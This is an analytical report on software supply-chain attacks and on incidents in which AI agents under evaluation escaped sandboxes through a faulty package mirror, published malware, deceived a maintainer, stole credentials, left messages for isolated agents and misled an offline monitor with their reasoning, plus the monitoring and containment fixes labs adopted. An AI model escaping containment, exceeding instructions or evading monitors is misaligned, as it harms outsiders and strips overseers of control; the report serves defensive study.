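At least one job in a CI pipeline needs credentials to publish the finished software, so Robinson recommends separating the workflows that test outsiders' code from those that release or deploy software. The testing jobs get a token that can only read the repository. Most projects lose little by this, though they need a separate workflow to label or comment on pull requests.

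When hackerbot-claw ran code in one of Datadog's pipelines, an organisation-wide setting also limited what it could do. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the workflow's token nominally had permission to write to pull requests, but Datadog had blocked all workflows from creating or approving them, and a mistake in one repository's workflow didn't override that rule. Datadog had also been replacing long-lived tokens with ones that workflows obtain as they run, and removing unused secrets from thousands of repositories.

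Untrusted code in one job can compromise a separate job if the two share files. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for secure builds, explains that one workflow ran a stranger's code with TanStack's permissions. The code altered a cache, a store of files that saves later jobs from downloading them again. The release job loaded the altered files, and the attackers used that job's identity to publish the malicious releases. In a July summary of its defences, GitHub says it has since limited the ability of less trusted workflows to change the cache that other workflows use.

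In June, GitHub (2026) also changed the standard step that workflows use to fetch code. By default, the step no longer fetches code from a fork's pull request into a job that has the project's own permissions. GitHub lets projects turn off this restriction because some legitimately need to fetch such code, for example to produce test reports that depend on a private package store.

Judging by Sharma's descriptions, the new default would probably have stopped hackerbot-claw's code from running at two of the five repositories where the attack worked (awesome-go and Trivy). It would not have stopped the attacks on the other three (Akri, Datadog and Microsoft), because a comment started those workflows and GitHub says the change does not cover that trigger. Those workflows needed a check on who had posted the comment. Datadog added one the same day, restricting the workflow to its own members.

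Robinson also recommends that a maintainer approve a workflow run before it uses an outside contributor's code. This would have interrupted most of the February attacks, which relied on the workflow starting before anyone read the change. The drawback is that newcomers have to wait for their test results, and a small project may take days to respond. Approval also helps only if the maintainer reads the change carefully. The agent in the AISI test submitted a genuine bug fix with malware hidden beside it, and a busy maintainer might well have let the tests run.

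Fixing ready-made steps to exact versions protects a project if someone moves a version label to malicious code, as happened at tj-actions and Trivy, but the project then has to update those versions itself. For example, workflows that followed a moving version label were due to receive GitHub's safer fetching step automatically in July, while projects that had fixed an exact version had to upgrade. A step may also depend on other steps that the project can't easily see. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) promised a file that would fix the versions of all of them, with a public preview in three to six months.

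In the same roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that its own runners allowed unrestricted outgoing traffic. It planned a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, where an intruder with full control of the runner could not alter it. Projects could first record where their builds connect and then block all other destinations. By late July, a technical preview could record traffic but could not yet block it. StepSecurity already sells a tool that blocks unknown destinations, and Sharma says it would have stopped hackerbot-claw's code from downloading its main part and sending out the stolen token. Sharma has a commercial interest in the tool, but the claim is plausible because the attacker used its own server for both steps.

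AI reviewers need similar limits. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's ready-made step for running Claude. They advise giving the model only the few tools it needs, keeping secrets out of the step where it runs, and checking its output before another step acts on it. A project can then tolerate an occasional successful prompt injection, because the injected instructions can't make the model do much. These limits also prevent the model from fixing the problems it finds, which is what some teams want it for.

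### Quarantine, new accounts and scanning by the registry

PyPI publishes a project's quarantine status in machine-readable form so that installers can warn users who already have the package. How quickly PyPI quarantines a project depends largely on who reports the problem. When attackers published malicious LiteLLM releases in March, the first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the project, according to PyPI (2026). PyPI automatically quarantined a second compromised project, Telnyx, because enough trusted reporters had flagged it.

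According to PyPI, LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and an estimated 40 to 50% of them fetch the latest version rather than a pinned one. At that rate, roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations would have received the malicious code during the delay of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Many were probably repeated runs of the same automated builds, so the number of affected organisations must be much smaller. Pinning an exact version other than the malicious one would have protected nearly all of them.

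Limits on new accounts can slow a flood like the one at RubyGems. PyPI now checks the reputation of email addresses at registration and rejects disposable ones. Such limits also exclude honest people: PyPI had blocked addresses from outlook.com and hotmail.com, two very common email services, and could not readmit them until it had a better check. The limits are also less likely to stop an AI agent than a person, who may get bored and give up, and Claude kept trying until it had a PyPI account.

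PyPI also no longer lets anyone add files to a release more than 14 days old, according to the rule Willison quotes. This stops an attacker with a stolen key from adding malware to a version that users have trusted for years. PyPI knew of no such attack and made the change as a precaution. The main drawback seems to be the inconvenience to maintainers who add files for new systems later.

Since July, npm has scanned packages before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. GitHub has not published how much malware the scan catches or how often it blocks legitimate packages.

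OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* says that npm was already scanning every version in April, and that plenty of malware still got through. It quotes GitHub as saying at the time that hundreds of new packages contained malicious code each day, and that a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. If the two numbers are about equal, half of all alarms would be false even if the scanner caught all the malware. GitHub had a person confirm each detection before acting. OpenSourceMalware doubts that a person can do this within five minutes, and expects the faster process to miss malware that waits before acting.

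### Short-lived credentials and signed build records

Attackers steal publishing keys because a single key can let them turn a popular package into malware. In October 2025, npm cut the default lifetime of new publishing keys from 30 days to seven and set the maximum, previously unlimited, at 90 days, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Maintainers who publish from CI now have to replace their keys more often, and seven days still leaves enough time for an attacker who uses a stolen key within minutes.

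Trusted publishing removes the stored key. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Each release also gets a signed record of where it was built (GitHub, 2025). npm opened the system to everyone in July 2025.

Adoption of trusted publishing is hard to judge. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined 27 of the most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half did not use it. This is only a rough indication that many important projects have yet to switch, because the sample is very small, the article gets the feature's launch date wrong, and Commit sells package scores.

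SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for signed build records. Each record identifies the build system, repository and workflow that produced a package, and the signature shows that nobody has changed the record since. At build level 2, which npm's records meet, a hosted build system must sign the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't influence another and build steps can't reach the signing key.

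Provenance records work well against impostors, because someone who uploads a package under a similar name can't produce a record from the real project's repository. They offer little protection if an attacker takes over the real project's pipeline. TanStack's malicious releases had valid records that correctly named its repository and release workflow. The SLSA project says a build system at level 3 of its standard would have blocked the route through the shared cache, but that the standard doesn't cover the unsafe workflow that let the attackers in.

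To reach SLSA level 3 on GitHub, a project currently has to build through a shared workflow that it doesn't write itself, so it has to trust whoever controls that workflow. SLSA also suggests a simpler measure, which is to monitor for releases from failed runs. Both runs that published TanStack's malicious releases had ended in failure, so such a monitor could have raised the alarm within minutes.

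In June, attackers published more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages, also with valid records. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. npm's trusted publishing accepted the releases, and the main branch's protection didn't stop them because the attackers never touched that branch. A level 3 build system would probably have built these packages too. A rule that accepted only releases built from the main branch would have been more useful. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with a valid record.

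Requiring a person to confirm each release addresses this problem more directly. With npm's staged publishing, a workflow can only prepare a release, and a maintainer must approve it using a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends limiting workflows to preparing releases. Since September, maintainers can't approve a release until npm has finished scanning it. TanStack's maintainers would presumably have noticed 84 releases that none of them had started. However, staged publishing is optional, and a project that publishes many times a day loses some of the convenience of automation.

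### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). A name can become free when the owner renames, moves or deletes the repository. A stranger who took the abandoned name gained the right to publish the package without stealing anything.

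GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, which the identity token included, but npm wasn't checking it. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw applied only until the first release from the named repository. The packages at risk were those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository.

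Bloom counted more than 1,500 such packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The average is roughly 700 a month, so most were obscure, although a small package can matter if a popular one depends on it. GitHub already blocks reuse of the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom says it excluded those from its count. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on their own package and repositories, and they don't know whether anyone has used it in a real attack.

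Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October, GitHub announced that unused trusted-publishing arrangements now expire after 48 hours. The first successful release ties an arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. According to Zorz, GitHub has not said whether it also tied arrangements that had published before the change. npm has also stopped accepting identity tokens from workflows triggered by comments, the trigger that hackerbot-claw used against three of its targets.

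A malicious release made this way would also have carried a valid and truthful build record, since the package would have come from a repository with that name. Users who checked only the signature, or even the repository's name, could have missed the change of owner. Signed records give little protection if the systems that use them trust a name that can change hands. Claude's exercise on PyPI involved a similar weakness, because a fictional company's instructions relied on a package name that nobody owned.

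### Why waiting depends on scanners

A company can avoid many malicious releases by waiting a few days before it installs anything new. Socket reports that npm and three other JavaScript package managers now offer such a delay, which was unusual a year earlier. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating components, has waited at least three days by default since July, except for security fixes. Exempting those fixes limits the main drawback of waiting, which is running software with a known flaw for longer than necessary.

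Three days would have been ample for the malicious PyPI releases described so far. Claude's package was gone after roughly an hour by Anthropic's account, and the Agent Framework and LiteLLM releases within about three hours. But these are cases that somebody caught. Suppose people and scanners find a malicious release at a steady rate, taking m hours on average. The chance that nobody has found it after W hours is

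exp(−W / m)

With a three-day wait, W is 72 hours. If detection takes 24 hours on average, 5% of malicious releases are still undetected when the wait ends. If it takes ten days on average, 74% are still undetected. Malware that stays inactive for weeks is closer to the second case.

Waiting three days to install a new release gives researchers and automated scanners time to catch a bad one, according to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland. If every user waited and nobody scanned, users would install the same malware three days later. Some attacks are now discovered because an early victim notices something odd. As more companies wait, there are fewer early victims to notice attacks, so scanners have to find a larger share of the malware.

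Waiting therefore moves the first exposure from ordinary users to scanners. The PyPI incident is an extreme example because, if Anthropic's September account is right, all 15 machines that installed Claude's package belonged to security vendors. A scanner can't wait, because it has to examine the package before others use it, so it needs containment more than its customers do.

Relying on specialist companies to run untrusted packages is still reasonable, because a few dozen companies can use machines without credentials far more easily than millions of developers can. But it is reasonable only if the companies do this, and their customers have few ways to check. Customers could ask a vendor whether its scanner runs packages with credentials in reach and when the vendor last tested this.

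Developers also have less chance to check each installation. Zorz cites Bloom's estimate that AI coding agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. The estimate comes from one vendor's data on dozens of organisations. Even if the true numbers are much lower, few people will check every package by hand, so the installer's default settings matter more. GitHub says that npm version 12 turns off scripts that run during installation unless the user approves them. Without that approval, malicious code in a package can't run until a program uses the package.

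### Which controls would have helped

The ratings below are inferences from the public accounts, except where a cell names the company that reported the effect or made the fix. The security vendor and RubyDoc have not published their own post-mortems. "Prevents" means the control would probably have stopped the main harm if it had worked as intended.

| Control | PyPI scanner | hackerbot-claw | RubyDoc | Hugging Face |
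|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not running strangers' code, or not in jobs with the project's permissions | Unsuitable, since the scanner has to run packages | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents (Hugging Face made this fix) |
| A fresh virtual machine for each job | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits |
| No real credentials in reach | Prevents | Prevents the token thefts | No known effect | Limits |
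| No access to the cloud identity service | Unknown | No effect | Unknown | Limits |
| Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations | Prevents | Limits | Prevents | Little effect, unless the rules also cover the company's own platform |
| Read-only tokens and protected branches | Does not apply | Limits (Datadog reports this for its branch rules) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Approval before outsiders' code runs | Impractical | Prevents most attacks | Impractical | Impractical |
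| Limits on new accounts | Delays | Little effect | Limits | Little effect |
| Waiting some days before processing | Unsuitable for a scanner | Does not apply | Limits | Little effect |
| Signed build records | No effect | No effect on the break-ins | No effect | No effect |

Keeping credentials out of reach helps most in the two cases where agents went on to enter other systems. It is rated only "limits" at Hugging Face because code that took over a worker could still have read some of the private datasets the workers had access to. Hugging Face has not said whether its workers now hold narrower credentials, which would matter most if somebody found another way to run code on the workers.

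Delaying builds of new packages by a day or two looks useful for RubyDoc. RubyGems began removing the May packages soon after the flood started, so a delay would have kept many of them from being built. Honest authors would get their documentation slightly later, but a documentation site has no urgent need to process a package in its first hour.

The bottom row should not count against SLSA, because none of the four break-ins depended on passing off a release as somebody else's. The nearest case came after the token theft at Trivy, when an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. A signed record of origin might have exposed that release if the marketplace had required one, though Aqua's post-mortem suggests that someone other than hackerbot-claw published it. In the PyPI, RubyDoc and Hugging Face incidents, the packages and datasets came from the accounts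 that appeared to have sent them, even where the agents had stolen the accounts, so a perfect record of each package's origin would have correctly shown the scanner that the code came from a stranger.

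## Isolating and monitoring agents at the AI developer

Claude published its package and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from test environments that their developers believed had no open internet connection. If the developers had been right, neither attack could have happened, however weak the outside services were.

### Why a sealed test environment has a package mirror

An agent in a coding or security test writes and runs programs, which often need packages that nobody installed in advance. If the tester provides only a fixed set, an agent might fail because a common library is missing and look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore gave its agents a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It set the network rules separately from the container, and the rules varied between workloads.

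An agent that installs packages directly from PyPI or npm needs internet access. Developers usually use a package mirror instead, a server on their own network that keeps copies of public packages and downloads missing ones on request. The agent contacts only the mirror, so the developer can block every other address. A mirror also makes installation more reliable, because packages it has already copied can be installed while the public registry is down. In its first announcement of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said its tests allowed network access only for installing packages through such a mirror, which ran another company's software.

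However, a mirror of this kind accepts requests from agents the developer has reason to distrust, and it can reach the internet to fetch what they request. A flaw in the mirror can therefore give an agent a way out even if the agent's own sandbox holds.

### One open connection and one faulty mirror

A misconfiguration in the exercises that Irregular had built led to Anthropic's incidents, and it was the simpler of the two failures. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until July. Trying to reach a public address from inside the environment would have revealed the mistake in seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

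On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package mirror, which OpenAI had added to limit internet access, and the mirror became the main route to the internet.

OpenAI had repaired that mirror days earlier. After agents took control of it in late June, the company blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and stopped giving new workloads a shared credential. The agents needed a different flaw to get out again, and they found one within days. Fixing each known flaw was necessary, but the mirror was still connected to both sides, and the agents were still looking for new flaws.

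Many workloads used the shared credential to install packages, and it let agents from unrelated tests leave files on the mirror for each other. The agents built their first message board this way, without exploiting any flaw. A separate read-only credential for each job would have prevented that board. It might not have prevented the one that agents built on 8 July, after OpenAI's repairs, because they used another function of the mirror.

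### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a micro-VM. It initially blocked all their outgoing traffic and later removed the mirror from the environment. OpenAI said its early restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". This is plausible because agents could no longer install packages in the usual way.

The change to micro-VMs addressed a weakness that two of the agents had exploited on 9 July, when they separately took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test sandbox. OpenAI's longer-term plan requires all high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with restricted access to the host.

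The plan also puts two layers of network control around that code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster it runs in. An agent that takes over its sandbox and switches off the rules there should still have to get past the cluster's firewall. Further controls are meant to stop any workload or compromised service from changing its own network boundary. If each layer wrongly let traffic through in 1% of cases, and the failures were independent, both would do so in only 0.01%. But if both layers allow traffic to a mirror that can reach the internet, a flaw in the mirror defeats both. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing its supporting services, and it now forbids high-risk workloads any indirect route to the internet, except through a service that supplies cached web content to the workflows that need it.

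OpenAI regularly tests these boundaries by using its own models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for its agents and large-scale attempts to break out of it. Its findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. These flaws are a good reason not to rely on the virtual machine alone. OpenAI has since resumed frontier training.

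OpenAI also needed a faster way to stop its agents. On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running, and by 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down. They then found another version of the model still running, and shut it down on 29 July. In August, OpenAI was building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. AISI, which had a single evaluation to stop, ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert.

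### Anthropic's repairs and its rules for partners

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier (a model that sorts behaviour into allowed and forbidden) that checks an agent's actions while the agent works. If the agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

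Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a similar classifier for them. A model that lost reward whenever the classifier caught it might learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the training version so as not to encourage this.

For its own cybersecurity tests, the company moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation and asked unreleased models to try to break out. It also searched the records of recent evaluations that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

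Anthropic had already made a large security effort in the spring. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. None of this protected the environments at Irregular, which is why the August measures include requirements for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

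- The test environment has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
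- Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that there is no access. An instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, whereas the statement became false and helped to mislead Claude.

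The escape test has to be long to catch rare flaws. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that a model finds in one run out of 1,000. A trial of 100 runs would miss it about 90% of the time, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs would find it more than 99% of the time. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length, ideally inside a second sandbox in case the first one fails. The risk is even greater if agents can pass notes to each other, because all of them can then use what one discovers.

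### What the monitors would have caught

Both companies have since tested their monitoring on records of their own incidents. The tests were done in hindsight, and both companies have an interest in the result.

Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block actions, catch the behaviour reliably. It also tested three systems that it had not built for sandbox escapes.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
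|---|---|---|---|
| Product classifiers against cyberattacks | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |
| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% | Flagged, after the model itself noticed the harm |

The product classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but only because they would have blocked the tests themselves. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, when the model had done little more than read instructions describing an attack exercise. This is reassuring about ordinary use, since customers use Claude with these classifiers on. However, Anthropic leaves both the classifiers and auto mode out of tests that measure how well a model can hack, because they flag too much.

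Auto mode asks the user what to do after it has refused three actions in a row. If refusals occurred randomly at the rates in the table, Mythos 5 would reach that point after about seven actions on average, and the research model after about 3,100. Real refusals probably come in clusters, so 3,100 may be too high. Still, Anthropic accepts that auto mode might not have prevented harm in the research model's case, because the attack looked unusually like a normal exercise.

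Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the offline monitor in the PyPI case. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raised an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

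OpenAI also monitors its agents' reasoning. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, its monitors already covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the attack came. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This wider coverage may matter more than any improvement in the monitors.

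Two things weaken the claim somewhat. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is partly to be expected. Paging responders also doesn't stop the activity by itself, and the responders to the June alert let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

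On 11 July, the group of agents averaged roughly 160 recorded actions every half hour. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the notification to go out, so agents at that pace could take about 320 actions over the full hour before a pause. It is working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Anthropic's live monitor avoids the delay by blocking the action first and alerting a person afterwards.

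Blocking is practical only if false alarms are rare. In the roughly 141,000 runs of Anthropic's first review, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless runs would have interrupted about 1,400. False alarms are harder to avoid in a hacking test because the agent is supposed to probe machines and look for ways in, so the monitor has to distinguish the machines the agent was allowed to probe from those it wasn't. Neither company's results from reviewing past runs show how often its live monitoring would interrupt legitimate work.

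### Internet access during tests

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have and to let them download tools. A serious argument for this is that if a test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the developer may release it with weak safeguards, putting the whole public at risk.

Tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. In AISI's test, agents acted against real people or organisations in about 8% of runs. The rate elsewhere could be very different, because some of AISI's prompts were faulty and some of its agents followed earlier ones. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with older models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

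Internet access can also make a test less accurate. An agent that can search the web may find the answer instead of working it out, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. Its score is then weak evidence of whether it could have broken into the target by itself.

A tester can keep some realism without an open connection by supplying tools from a local store, saved copies of web pages or a short list of approved sites. The agent then can't look up a software flaw published that morning, as a real attacker could. Restricted access also needs careful testing. In May, OpenAI's agents set up an application on Hugging Face with other people's credentials, going through the company's controlled web service rather than the faulty mirror. Other agents posted on the German wiki through what was apparently read-only access.

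In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against these risks. Its August rules make isolation the default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI staff must now actively justify internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It resumed most of its evaluations on 1 October.

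Running tests without internet access by default seems right. Many tests need the internet only to get tools, which a mirror can supply if it is also cut off from the internet or well contained. Open access is easier to defend when a test examines how an agent uses live information, and then only with a monitor that can block an action before it reaches anyone.

### Why clear instructions can't replace isolation

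Clear limits and solvable tasks make an agent less likely to look for a way out. In Anthropic's reruns, a fresh reminder of the scope usually stopped Mythos 5, and allowing the research model to give up stopped it as well. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope. These measures take little effort, so evaluators have little reason to leave them out.

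But each has already failed. Many of OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond clear instructions. At AISI, some agents acted against outsiders even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

Testers also cannot easily guarantee that a task is solvable. The hardest tests are useful partly because nobody knows whether a model can pass them. A tester can confirm that a solution exists by having an expert write one, but this is slow for hundreds of tasks. A solvable task can become impossible during the run, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents when the target became unreachable.

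Any remaining risk adds up over many runs. If better instructions cut AISI's 8% rate to 0.8%, agents would still act against outsiders in about eight of every 1,000 runs with open internet access. An effective network block would protect outsiders in all 1,000, however the agents interpreted their instructions.

Network blocks fail too, as OpenAI's did in July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If an agent finds a gap in its sandbox, it escapes unless a monitor stops it in time or it decides not to go through.
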